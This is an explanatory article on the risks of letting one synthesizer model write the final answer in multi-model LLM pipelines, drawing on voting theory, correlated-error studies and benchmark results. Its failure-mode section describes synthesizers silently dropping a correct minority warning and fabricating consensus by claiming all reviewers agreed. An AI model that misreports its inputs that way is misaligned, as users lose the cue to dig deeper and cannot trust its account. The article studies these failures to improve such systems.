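# Risks of letting one model write the final answer in multi-model pipelines

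## How a synthesizing model produces the final answer

A multi-model pipeline is a program that sends one question to several large language models and turns their replies into a single answer. Developers build these pipelines because one model may be stronger at code and another at research, and a user often can't tell in advance which to ask. In many current systems, an additional language model reads the replies and writes a new answer, which the user sees.

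A *proposer* is a model whose reply goes to the *synthesizer*, the model that reads all the proposers' replies and writes the final answer. The synthesizer is also called an aggregator, chairman or judge. It has *final authorship* when no later step can restore what it changed or left out.

### One question, start to finish

Suppose a small firm wants to know whether to sign a supply contract. The program sends the question and the contract to three models, A, B and C, at the same time, and none sees the others' work. A and B recommend signing after minor changes. C advises against signing because clause 14 gives the firm's product designs to the supplier as soon as the contract is signed.

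Some pipelines add a round of mutual review here. The program sends all three reviews to each model and asks it to criticize or rank them. C might then object that A and B overlooked clause 14.

The program then combines the firm's question, the three reviews, any criticism, and an instruction to write one answer into a single prompt. The synthesizer responds to this prompt as it would to any other, generating new text piece by piece. The program doesn't copy sentences from the reviews into the answer, so clause 14 appears there only if the synthesizer writes it again.

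### The Mixture-of-Agents design

The common form of this arrangement dates from June 2024. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) arranged models in layers, with each model reading everything the previous layer wrote. They cite an earlier system, from 2023, in which Jiang, Ren and Lin trained a special model to fuse candidate answers. Mixture-of-Agents needed only prompts, not training, so anyone with ordinary access to a few models could build one.

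Call the user's question $x_1$, and let layer $i$ contain $n$ models, $A_{i,1}$ to $A_{i,n}$. Then

$$y_i = \bigoplus_{j=1}^{n} [A_{i,j}(x_i)] + x_1, \qquad x_{i+1} = y_i$$

Here $A_{i,j}(x_i)$ is the text that model $j$ of layer $i$ writes when it receives $x_i$. The plain plus sign joins texts end to end. The circled plus puts the $n$ replies into a fixed instruction, the "Aggregate-and-Synthesize" prompt. So $y_i$ contains the instruction, the numbered replies and the original question, and every model in the next layer receives it as input, $x_{i+1}$. The last layer, $l$, needs only one model, and its output, $A_{l,1}(x_l)$, is the final answer.

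The default version uses six open-weight models and three layers. In the first layer, each model answers given only the question. In the second, each model writes a synthesis of all six answers. In the third, one of the six, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, merges the syntheses into the final answer, for a total of thirteen model calls. A lighter version drops the middle layer and uses a smaller Qwen model to write the final answer.

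Under this formula, each layer receives the original question and the previous layer's texts, but no earlier replies. In the three-layer version, the final model therefore does not receive the first six replies. If all six models in the middle layer drop a point from those replies, the final answer can include it only if the final model generates it independently.

Wang and colleagues instruct the model to write a single high-quality response to the user's query that is accurate, complete and well structured. They warn it that some of the information in the replies "may be biased or incorrect" and add that the response "should not simply replicate the given answers". They are therefore asking the model to rewrite the replies, but they do not ask it to preserve a minority view, state how many proposers held a position, or list what it left out.

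In one of the paper's worked examples, a user wants to talk about "Smooth", which the user describes as a song by Rob Thomas. The final text includes one proposer's point that the song was a collaboration with Santana and another's that it spent twelve weeks at the top of the Billboard chart. It also keeps a lot of phrasing from Qwen's own first-round reply. Qwen was both a proposer and the final writer, and the paper notes "a high preference for its own content". This is a single example, but many pipelines give one model both roles, and in those the final writer may also favour its own draft.

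The name Mixture-of-Agents comes from mixture-of-experts networks, in which a gate assigns a numerical weight to each expert sub-network's output before the network adds the outputs together. In Mixture-of-Agents, a language model acts as both gate and expert, using only text. This synthesizer also gives some replies more influence than others, but unlike a gate, it produces no weights that an engineer can inspect.

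### Who writes the last text in three later systems

In LLM Council, which Andrej Karpathy posted to GitHub in November 2025, models answer a query and rank each other's work, and then "a Chairman LLM produces the final response", according to his description quoted in Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025). VentureBeat's *A weekend vibe code hack by Andrej Karpathy quietly sketches the missing* reports that it was a weekend project that he declined to support.

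In a lightly modified copy of the code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and software, each council member receives all the first-round replies, including its own, under neutral labels such as "Response A". It comments on the strengths and weaknesses of each reply and ranks them. The chairman then receives the question, the replies and the full text of every review.

The chairman's prompt lists the replies under the models' real names, but the reviews still refer to "Response A" and "Response B", and the program leaves out the key that connects them. The chairman therefore has to infer from order or content which reply a criticism concerns. The program also calculates each reply's average rank, but returns it alongside the final answer instead of giving it to the chairman. The chairman doesn't have to favour the top-ranked reply. Its instructions are to write an answer that "represents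 the council's collective wisdom", and they are the same whether the council agreed or split.

In February 2026, Perplexity, an AI search company, launched a similar feature for paying customers called Model Council. Three models answer at once; CIOL's *Perplexity's Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem* gives Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.0 as examples. A separate synthesizer then reviews the three replies and writes one answer, as Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026) also reports. According to Shapiro's *Perplexity Launches “Model Council” to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models* (2026), the synthesizer resolves discrepancies "where possible" and marks where the models agree and differ.

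That marking is useful and goes further than anything in the Mixture-of-Agents instruction, but the synthesizer writes it too. A user who reads that the three models agree is relying on one model's account of their answers. Microsoft uses the same product name for a different arrangement in its Researcher tool, which keeps each model's full report and adds a summary of where they agree and differ. That summary can be just as mistaken, but the reader can check it against the original reports.

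OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models through one interface, released Fusion in June 2026. Fusion sends the prompt to a panel of one to eight models, three by default, which answer in parallel with web access. A judge model then compares the replies and writes a structured analysis of where they agree, where they contradict each other, which points only some models covered, which insights were unique to one model, and what blind spots remain.

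OpenRouter's own descriptions differ on which model writes the final answer. *Fusion*, the product's model page, says the judge writes it. *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion* (Thomas), the launch post, which also reports benchmark scores, says it is written by "the calling model", the one handling the user's request. *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (Thomas, 2026), an earlier version of the post from 29 May, also says the calling model writes it.

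The plugin guide, also titled OpenRouter's *Fusion*, settles the matter by describing judging and writing as separate steps, with the calling model doing the writing. When a developer sends a request to the ready-made name "openrouter/fusion", one model does both, so the model page is right about that case. When a developer attaches Fusion to a model of their own choosing, that model writes the answer and also does the judging unless they name another judge. A later guide, OpenRouter's *Fusion Router*, replaces the word "judge" with "analyst" and leaves the final answer to "your model".

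The writer in Fusion receives the panel's raw replies as well as the judge's analysis, according to OpenRouter's guide for developers who attach Fusion as a tool, also titled *Fusion*. It could therefore recover a point that the judge missed. If the judge fails, the writer gets only the raw replies. The "consensus" heading deserves some caution because it covers points on which all *or most* panel models agreed, and the judge treats these points as higher-confidence. With a panel of three, a two-to-one split can qualify. The calling model decides whether to consult the panel unless the developer requires it.

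### Voting, selection and synthesis

A program can choose among several replies without a synthesizer by counting identical answers and returning the most common one. This kind of vote works for a number or a multiple-choice letter, but not directly for three one-page contract reviews, because someone must first decide which reviews count as the same answer.

*Selection* means choosing one reply and passing it on unchanged. For comparison, Wang and colleagues built a version of this in which the model reads all six replies and may output only the identifier of the best one. *Synthesis* means writing a new text from several replies, and it may differ from all of them.

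The methods differ most clearly in what can happen to a correct input. A question is a *majority-correct case* if most proposers answer it correctly, and a *minority-correct case* if most are wrong but at least one is right.

| Situation | Voting | Selection | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every proposer is right | Returns the right answer | Returns a right answer | Can still introduce an error in the rewriting |
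| Majority-correct case | Returns the right answer | Can pick a wrong reply | Can adopt the wrong reply, or blend it with the right one |
| Minority-correct case | Loses the right answer if the mistaken proposers agree | Can pick the right reply | Can adopt the right reply, weaken it or drop it |
| Each reply is partly right | Cannot combine the good parts | Passes on one reply with its faults | Can combine the good parts |

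The argument for synthesis is that it can combine parts of several replies. Voting and selection can return nothing better than the best single reply, whereas a synthesizer can take the pricing advice from A, the delivery terms from B and clause 14 from C. Because it isn't limited to the existing replies, it can also get a question wrong that every proposer got right. Its output is also harder to audit. A program can check a selection step by comparing the output with the stored replies character by character, but someone has to compare meanings to check a synthesis.

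### A single point of failure

A component is a *single point of failure* if its failure brings down the whole system. Proposers back each other up, so if B crashes or misreads the contract, A and C remain. A synthesizer that writes the final answer has no such backup. In the LLM Council code on Hugging Face, for example, if the chairman returns nothing, the program substitutes an error message for the final answer, although it still has every council member's reply.

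The more important failures here are harder to notice than a crash because the output is still a fluent, finished answer. The firm's contract can illustrate the main ones.

The final answer gives the notice period as thirty days, although most of the inputs were right. A and C correctly read it as ninety days, while B states without hedging that it is thirty and cites a clause number.

On clause 14, by contrast, only C identified the problem. The synthesizer receives C's objection, possibly twice if there was a round of mutual review, and still recommends signing. The final answer may leave the objection out entirely. This is a *silent omission*, in which the synthesizer drops a point from its input without any notice. Or the answer may mention "some intellectual property considerations" and recommend signing anyway. *Critique uptake* means that a correct objection changes the next version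 of the answer, and it happens in neither case.

Finally, the answer might open by falsely stating that all three reviewers recommend signing. This is *fabricated consensus*, a final text that reports agreement the inputs do not contain. It does harm beyond the missing clause, because people consult several models partly to find out whether they agree. CIOL describes agreement in Perplexity's product as the user's cue to move faster, and disagreement as the cue to dig deeper. Fabricated consensus removes the firm's cue to dig deeper when the reviewers actually disagree.

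Two measures help distinguish these faults. The *support rate* is the share of sentences in the final text that the inputs back up. The *coverage rate* is the share of input points that the final text includes, answers or openly rejects. Suppose all twenty sentences of a final text are backed by A's or B's review, but the text deals with only nine of the ten distinct points in the three reviews. Its support rate is 100% and its coverage rate is 90%, and the missing point may be the one about clause 14. That omission doesn't affect the support rate, and it lowers the coverage rate only as much as a missing comment about invoice dates would.

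## What probability theory says about one final author

The mathematical case for asking several advisers goes back to 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet considered a group choosing between two answers, one of which is right. If each member picks the right answer with a probability $p$ above one half, and the members err independently, then a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows, approaching 100%. If $p$ is below one half, adding voters makes the vote less accurate.

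Condorcet's jury theorem requires voters to be competent and independent. Each voter must do better than a coin flip on the question, and one voter's mistake must not change the chance that the next voter makes it too. The theorem covers only votes, but that makes it a useful baseline. Counting votes takes little compute, so a synthesizer should do better than a count.

### Three proposers and a synthesizer

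As an illustration with invented rates, suppose three proposers answer a question that has two possible answers. They err independently, and each is right 70% of the time. The synthesizer always keeps a unanimous answer, and when only one proposer is right, it answers correctly 30% of the time.

| Proposers who are right | Share of questions | Vote | Synthesizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 34.3% | Right | Right |
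| Two | 44.1% | Right | Right unless it overturns the majority |
| One | 18.9% | Wrong | Right in 30% of these cases |
| None | 2.7% | Wrong | Wrong |

The vote scores 34.3 + 44.1 = 78.4%. The synthesizer's rescues add 0.3 × 18.9 = 5.67 points, so it beats the vote only if it overturns fewer than 5.67/44.1, or about 12.9%, of the correct two-to-one majorities.

More generally, let $r$ be the share of minority-correct cases that the synthesizer rescues and $\ell$ the share of correct two-to-one majorities that it loses. It beats the vote when

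$$3p^2(1-p)\,\ell < 3p(1-p)^2\,r, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \ell < \frac{1-p}{p}\,r.$$

At $p = 0.9$ and the same 30% rescue rate, the limit falls to about 3.3%, because correct majorities now outnumber correct minorities nine to one. Better proposers therefore leave the synthesizer less room for error. Researchers have measured rescues by testing synthesizers on cases where only a minority of the proposed answers are correct, and losses by adding wrong answers to right ones.

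The votes alone give the synthesizer no reason to overturn the majority. In a two-to-one split between equally good, independent proposers, the majority is right with probability exactly $p$, the accuracy of each proposer. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, under these conditions, no rule that uses only the answers can beat a majority vote. To do better, a synthesizer needs other information, such as the proposers' reasoning or its own knowledge.

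It also helps to know which proposers are stronger. With two possible answers, Ai and colleagues' best rule weights each vote by $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability that the proposer is right. A proposer that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and two that are right 70% of the time get 0.85 each, so the strong proposer should win even when the other two disagree with it.

Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, found some useful information beyond the vote. They drew 128 answers per question from one small model, divided them into sixteen groups and gave more weight to groups whose answers agreed. They moved most of the weight of less certain groups to groups with similar reasoning. On 12,032 multiple-choice questions, this method scored 42.2%, against 40.7% for a vote among the groups. The comparison favors the method a little, since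 a plain count of all 128 answers would already have used some of the information about certainty.

Real panels don't have a single value of $p$, but gains and losses are counted the same way. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies debated 1,754 benchmark questions. They split two to one on 686 of them, and the lone model was right on 175 of those. The paper measures success by net gain, which is the number of wrong majorities corrected minus the number of right ones overturned, divided by the total number of questions. A language model that read the debates and ruled on them had a negative net gain, so it did worse than a plain vote. A small statistical classifier trained on features of the debates had a positive net gain. Of its reversals that changed whether the answer was right, 81.2% corrected a wrong answer.

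### Errors that extra proposers can't repair

The illustration assumed that the synthesizer never gets a question wrong when every proposer is right. If it does so 2% of the time, and the proposers are each right 70% of the time, accuracy falls by about 0.7 points. The share of correct majorities the synthesizer can lose and still break even then drops from 12.9% to 11.3%.

The synthesizer does more damage when each proposer is 90% accurate. All three are then right on 72.9% of questions, so getting the same 2% of those wrong lowers accuracy by about 1.5 points. Exactly one proposer is right on only 2.7% of questions, and recovering the correct answer in 30% of those cases adds back 0.8 points. This synthesizer is therefore less accurate than the majority vote even if it never overturns a correct two-to-one majority.

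Adding proposers doesn't remove the synthesizer's own errors. Its easiest inputs should be those where every proposer is correct. If it fails on 2% of those, and at least as often on mixed inputs, its accuracy can't exceed 98% however many proposers there are. A majority vote among independent proposers that are each right 70% of the time exceeds 98% accuracy with twenty-five voters and keeps improving as more are added.

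A reviewer placed after the synthesizer can catch some errors, but if it sees only the final text, it can't restore what the synthesizer left out. Suppose two panels give the firm identical advice on its contract, except that one includes C's warning about clause 14. If the synthesizer writes the same answer for both, a reader can't tell which panel it came from. The general rule, known in information theory as the data processing inequality, is that no processing of the final text can increase the information it carries about the inputs. The reviewer therefore needs C's reply to recover the warning. It might find clause 14 by reading the contract again, but that would be a new review, which could also miss the clause.

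### When the models make the same mistakes

Language models are trained on overlapping data, and their errors are not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors coincide more often among individually accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a base architecture.

One way to measure the cost is to ask how many independent voters a panel is worth. If $k$ voters have an average pairwise error correlation of $\bar\phi$, the effective number of votes is

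$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.391, which made the nine models worth about 2.18 independent ones. Their vote scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected if the models had been independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli used the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer and deliberately included items that divided them, so some of the answers counted as wrong may be defensible. Still, a separate test on choosing the better of two replies gave almost the same effective number, 2.0.

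*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that, in a model where voters' errors partly depend on a common factor, the vote's error rate levels off above zero as the panel grows. If each proposer is right 70% of the time, and the hidden variables that determine whether they err have a correlation of 0.5, the paper's formula puts the accuracy of an infinitely large panel at about 77%. That is lower than the 78.4% from three independent proposers.

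*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A synthesizer that always recognized the right answer when a model gave it would have scored at least that high, but it would sometimes have had to side with one or two models against a dozen.

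That is harder if the synthesizer makes the same mistakes as the proposers, and it usually comes from the same small pool of models. In the example with three 70% proposers, a synthesizer that follows its own judgment whenever they split, and is right 80% of the time whichever side has the majority, raises total accuracy to 84.7%. But if it often makes the same mistake as the two wrong proposers, it might side with a lone correct proposer only 40% of the time while still overturning 20% of correct two-to-one majorities. Total accuracy would then fall to 77.1%, below the vote. He et al. attribute their language-model judge's poor result to shared blind spots, although a judge that was too quick to overrule majorities would also have had a negative net gain.

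In principle, synthesis has one advantage over selection, because a synthesizer can write a correct answer when every proposer is wrong. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that if the proposers are all wrong together on a share $\beta$ of questions, no method that returns one of their answers can score above $1-\beta$. In the illustration $\beta$ is only 2.7%, but Chen found that 67 real models all failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. That was more than twice the rate implied by the correlations between pairs of models, so even a developer who has measured those correlations can underestimate how often the whole panel fails.

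### How often a panel looks divided

Condorcet's theorem is about whether the majority is right, but a user who sees the individual answers also sees whether they agree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often a panel of independent advisers looks divided. They count dissent as visible when at least two advisers take each side, since a single mistake can't produce that split. For $K$ advisers, with $K$ at least 4 and $q = 1-p$, its probability is

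$$P_{\text{vis}} = 1 - q^{K-1}(Kp+q) - p^{K-1}(Kq+p).$$

The two subtracted terms are the probability that at most one adviser is right and the probability that at most one is wrong. As the panel grows, visible dissent becomes almost certain, even when the advisers are accurate. With twenty advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, but the user sees a split about 61% of the time.

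As a panel grows, a visible split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority if the advisers' accuracy $p$ is below 80%. For large panels of $K$ advisers, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like $(2\sqrt{pq})^K$, where $q = 1 - p$, and the chance of seeing no split shrinks roughly like $p^K$. These rates are equal when $4pq = p^2$, which gives $p = 4/5$. At or above that accuracy, a correct majority is always more likely than a split. Below it, a split first becomes at least as likely at 6 advisers if $p$ is 0.6, at 14 if it is 0.7 and at 32 if it is 0.75. Voting still works at these sizes because a divided panel can have a correct majority.

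Disagreement among a synthesizer's inputs is therefore normal, and the synthesizer has no reason to hide it. The size of the split also indicates how likely the majority is to be right. With fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six. If the final text gives only the winning answer, the user can't tell a close vote from a lopsided one.

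The definition doesn't apply to a panel of three, but in the earlier illustration, three independent proposers, each 70% accurate, agree on only 37% of questions. If full agreement appears much more often than that in the final texts from such a panel, either the proposers' errors coincide or the synthesizer is fabricating agreement. A developer would have to read the stored replies to find out which.

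Correlation also makes real agreement less reassuring. In Sasahara and colleagues' simulations of fourteen advisers, each right 70% of the time, a strong correlation reduced visible splits from about 95% of questions to 63%. It also raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers from one in twenty million to about one in 66. The paper recommends keeping a minority's warning of a serious risk visible even when the system presents a reconciled answer, as the firm would want for clause 14. The paper doesn't test how users respond to such warnings.

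### Debate and the pull of the majority

In some pipelines the models read each other's replies and answer again before anyone writes the final text. Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate*, a 2024 conference paper, analysed what repeated opinions do in such a debate. They assume that a model infers some underlying idea $\theta$ from what it reads and then writes from that idea. Given a question $x$ and replies $z_1$ to $z_n$, the weight on each idea is

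$$P(\theta \mid x, z_1,\dots,z_n) \propto P(\theta)\,P(x\mid\theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n}P(z_j\mid\theta).$$

Each reply multiplies the weight of the ideas that fit it. If each reply triples the odds of its own idea over a rival idea, two replies against one favour the majority by a factor of 3, and ten against one by a factor of nearly 20,000. Estornell and Liu prove that, in the limit of many similar replies, the next answer depends only on their shared idea, not on the dissenting replies or even the question. They also prove that when the shared idea is a misconception, expected accuracy falls as more of the models hold it.

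A synthesizer is in the same position as a debater in the second round, so the same pull toward the majority should apply to it. The theorem describes a limit, so it doesn't establish how strong the pull is with three replies. The formula also treats every reply as separate evidence, which is wrong when proposers share errors. A synthesizer that discounted repetition would resist the majority better. The paper's experiments used older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which did become more likely to give an answer as more copies of it appeared in their input.

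Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, reached a milder conclusion from a different model, in which each debater adds its peers' answers to a running count. Under their conditions, belief in the right answer can rise or fall in individual debates, but the average stays the same from round to round, and most of the benefit comes from voting.

They also tested a version in which a central model merges the replies of five agents, much like a synthesizer. With Qwen2.5-7B and two rounds, this version averaged 65.5% across seven benchmarks, while a plain vote averaged 76.9%. Most of the gap came from arithmetic and school mathematics, and the central model was slightly ahead on professional medicine, at 81.6% to 79.4%. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, so the size of the gap may differ in current systems.

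### What these models leave out

Most of this theory assumes a short list of possible answers that a program can count. When the list is long, votes spread across many answers. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) describes a test with twenty voters on 1,500 clinical cases and more than a hundred possible diseases, where voting beat the best single model by only 1.8 points.

The answer format also affects how often all the models fail on the same question. Chen gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without multiple-choice options. With the options, at least one model got each question right. Without them, all the models failed on the same ten questions, according to a grading panel of five language models.

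A contract review is even less like a vote, because it makes many separate points and each reviewer covers only some of them. In the firm's case, A and B never mentioned clause 14. A two-answer model would count their silence as two votes against C, but they may have overlooked the clause, so their silence is weak evidence that C is wrong. Choi and colleagues suggest extending their theory to open-ended text by grouping replies with similar meanings. But grouping by overall recommendation would put A and B together and omit C's point about clause 14.

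The more points a review has, the more likely a synthesizer is to drop at least one. If it keeps each point with a probability of 98%, independently of the others, it keeps all the points of a ten-point review only 82% of the time.

The break-even rule also weights every mistake equally. The firm would probably accept several errors about invoice dates in exchange for one rescued warning about clause 14, so the loss rate it could tolerate might be far from the 12.9% in the illustration.

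## Benchmark gains and failure records of systems in use

Synthesizers often produce better answers than any of the models whose replies they read. When Wang and colleagues introduced Mixture-of-Agents, a version built only from open-weight models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni. The score reflects how often a judge based on GPT-4 prefers a system's answers to GPT-4's own on a set of real user instructions. Two companies have since reported similar gains with much newer models on harder work.

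### OpenRouter's tests on DRACO

OpenRouter tested Fusion, its panel service, on DRACO, a benchmark from Perplexity with 100 research tasks in ten fields, including law, medicine and finance. According to *DRACO* (2026), the tasks come from real requests to Perplexity's research tool. Each task has a rubric of about 39 weighted criteria. Roughly half cover factual accuracy and the rest cover breadth and depth, presentation, and citations. Some criteria have negative weights, so an answer loses points for faults such as dangerous medical advice.

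Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview graded every answer three times against each criterion. Thomas reports the average scores out of 100. Opus 4.8 was the synthesizer for every panel in the June 2026 results:

| Proposers | Merged answer | Best proposer alone | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, GPT-5.5 | 69.0 | 65.3 | 3.7 |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3 | 60.0 | 8.3 |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 67.6 | 60.0 | 7.6 |
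| Opus 4.8, Opus 4.8 | 65.5 | 58.8 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7 | 60.3 | 4.4 |

Every merged answer beat both the best proposer and Opus 4.8 working alone. The Fable figures cover only 93 tasks because the model's content filters blocked the other seven. The cheap panel in the last row came within a point of Fable 5 at half the cost, although a more expensive model wrote the panel's answer.

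In the fourth row, Opus 4.8 answered each question twice and then merged its two replies, which raised its score from 58.8% to 65.5%. Replacing one of those replies with GPT-5.5's added another 2.1 points. So about three quarters of the 8.8-point gain over Opus alone didn't require a second model. Some of the rest may reflect GPT-5.5's slightly higher score.

Thomas concludes that much of the improvement comes from the synthesis step. But two Opus runs also do more research than one, since each can find different sources. Thomas suggests elsewhere in the post that Opus would have scored higher with a larger budget for tool calls. If each run had its own budget, merging two runs gave Opus some of that extra research. To separate the effects, OpenRouter would have to give a single Opus run the same total budget and let it revise its draft, but it reports no such test.

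The size of the gain also depends heavily on the solo scores. In the 29 May version of the post, Thomas reported 63.8% for the same cheap panel with Gemini 3 Flash as synthesizer, 21.8 points above the 42.0% that the panel's best member scored alone. In June the gain was only 4.4 points. The merged score had hardly changed by then, but DeepSeek's solo score had risen from 40.6% to 60.3% and Kimi's from 27.3% to 53.7%. Neither version explains the rise. The June version describes blocking websites that carried the grading rubric, but that should have lowered scores if it had any effect.

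In the May tests, adding Gemini 3.1 Pro as a third proposer to a panel of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 barely changed the overall score, which fell from 66.0% to 65.9%. Gemini scored 43.5% alone. Adding it raised the panel's score on academic questions by 2.4 points and lowered its score on general knowledge by 2.7. Thomas wrote that one model on a panel can "hold back the others".

### When weaker proposers lower quality

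Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) had already studied both effects in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*. They repeated the AlpacaEval experiment with two layers and the same synthesizer, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat. Merging replies from six different models scored 59.1%. Merging six replies from the strongest of them, WizardLM-2-8x22B, scored 65.7%, compared with 53.1% for that model alone. They call the second arrangement Self-MoA. Its advantage over the mixed panel suggests that the weaker models' replies lowered the score more than their variety raised it.

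To measure that trade-off, they tested more than 70 sets of proposers on each of three benchmarks and fitted the equation

$$t = \alpha q + \beta d + \gamma,$$

where $t$ is the accuracy of the merged answer, $q$ is the proposers' average accuracy and $d$ measures how much their replies differ. Both $q$ and $d$ are in standard deviations, which makes their coefficients comparable. On competition mathematics, a one-step increase in quality went with 4.7 points of accuracy, and the same increase in diversity with 2.8. On a test of reasoning about code the figures were 4.5 and 1.4, and on general knowledge 2.6 and 1.8. Diversity helped on all three, but quality helped more.

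In another experiment, Li and colleagues merged thirty replies from one small model, then added replies from a second. The score rose by around 2% when the second model was about as accurate as the first, but fell by more than 1.5% when it was 5% less accurate.

The synthesizer's own ability matters too. In tests with three specialized models, a general model merged thirteen different mixtures of replies. On both mathematics and code, every mixture scored below the best specialist working alone. The synthesizer was much weaker at mathematics than the mathematics specialist, and even when it received only that specialist's replies, it scored 68.4%, compared with the specialist's own 69.6%.

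However, Self-MoA depends on choosing the best model for a question, which developers often don't know in advance. When Li and colleagues averaged results over all three benchmarks and used the best all-round model for Self-MoA, two of the thirteen mixtures beat it, by 0.17 and 0.35 points. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), a mixed group of models also beat the best single model on a formal logic benchmark, but it used voting and debate instead of a synthesizer.

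Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, argue that diverse proposers are useful mainly to a system that selects one reply. Let $M$ be the average quality of the replies, $O$ the average quality of the best reply to each question, and $\mu$ the quality of the best single model. A selector has quality $s=0$ if it chooses at random and $s=1$ if it always finds the best reply. In their model, a diverse panel beats the best single model only when

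$$s > s^* = \frac{\mu - M}{O - M}.$$

For example, if $M$ is 60, $O$ is 80 and $\mu$ is 70, the selector must capture more than half of the available gain. Weaker proposers lower $M$, which increases the share the selector must capture, unless they also supply enough of the best replies to raise $O$.

Maryanskyy and colleagues compared selection with synthesis on 42 tasks. A panel of judge models preferred the selected reply to a single model's answer in most comparisons, but didn't prefer the synthesized answer on any task. The judging partly favoured selection because some of the judges that picked replies also scored them. Fully independent judges agreed on the direction of the results, but the win rates shrank by 53 to 67%.

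They model synthesis as no better than taking an average reply. That can't be true in general, since merged answers beat the best proposer in both OpenRouter's tests and Self-MoA. Differences in grading may explain some of the conflict. A DRACO rubric gives credit for each point an answer covers, which suits a text assembled from several reports. A judge comparing two whole answers may prefer the more coherent one.

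### LiteLLM's coding test

In *Model Fusion*, LiteLLM, which makes software for routing requests to different models, tested fusion on 21 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, where an agent works in the command line. Claude Fable-5 alone solved 9 tasks. The system solved 14 when Fable-5, Opus-5 and Kimi-K3 each proposed the next piece of work and Fable-5 merged the proposals.

Fusion and Fable-5 on its own solved the same eight tasks. Fusion solved six more that Fable-5 had missed, including recovering a password and finding an eigenvalue, but timed out on one that Fable-5 had solved. Fable-5 had also timed out on two of the six tasks that only fusion solved.

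This evidence is weak because each system was run only once and the results differed on only seven tasks. If the two systems were equally good and each of those tasks was a coin flip, a split of six to one or wider, in either direction, would happen one time in eight. LiteLLM calls the result "directional". It didn't test Fable-5 merging several of its own proposals, so it is unclear whether the other two models were necessary.

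Fusion raised the total bill from $67.13 to $91.64, but lowered the cost per solved task from $7.46 to $6.55. Most of the money went to Fable-5, which was both a proposer and the synthesizer. The median step took 30 seconds instead of 6, though the system needed fewer than half as many steps.

Both companies have a commercial interest in these results. OpenRouter sells Fusion, and LiteLLM used its post to invite readers to apply for early access to its version. But the gains are large and close to those in academic work, so developers have good reason to try a synthesizer on research or coding tasks.

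### How multi-agent systems fail

Benchmark scores count successes, so researchers have to read these systems' logs to learn how they fail. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected and analyzed 1,642 traces (complete records of a run) from seven open-source frameworks doing programming, mathematics and general office-type tasks.

Six experts read about 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and described the failures without a prepared list. Three annotators then labelled small batches independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions until they agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) This produced a list of fourteen failure types, called MAST. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection, and its labels matched the experts' less closely, with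 a kappa of 0.77.

| Group | Failure type | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Not recognizing when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
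| | Drifting from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Checking the result | Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| | No check, or an incomplete one | 8.2% |
| | An incorrect check | 9.1% |

The percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of all the failures that o1 labelled, not of all runs. Ignored input, the type closest to a synthesizer dropping an objection, made up only 1.9%. Missing and faulty checks together made up 17.3%. In one case, agents reviewing a chess program confirmed that it compiled but didn't test it against the rules of chess.

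The low figure for ignored input is weak evidence about synthesizers, because none of the seven frameworks has several models answer the same question for another model to merge. Most divide the work among roles such as programmer and tester, or have a supervisor direct specialists. Cemri and colleagues also warn that missing information can look the same whether an agent withheld it, ignored it or lost it from its history, so some cases of ignored input may be counted under other headings.

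The rate of ignored input also varies widely between models. In 100 runs of each of two programming frameworks, the labelling model recorded ignored input 42 and 40 times when the agents used CodeLlama-7b, an old and small model, and 2 and 12 times when they used the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Current models may well do better than either, but a developer can't assume so without checking the logs.

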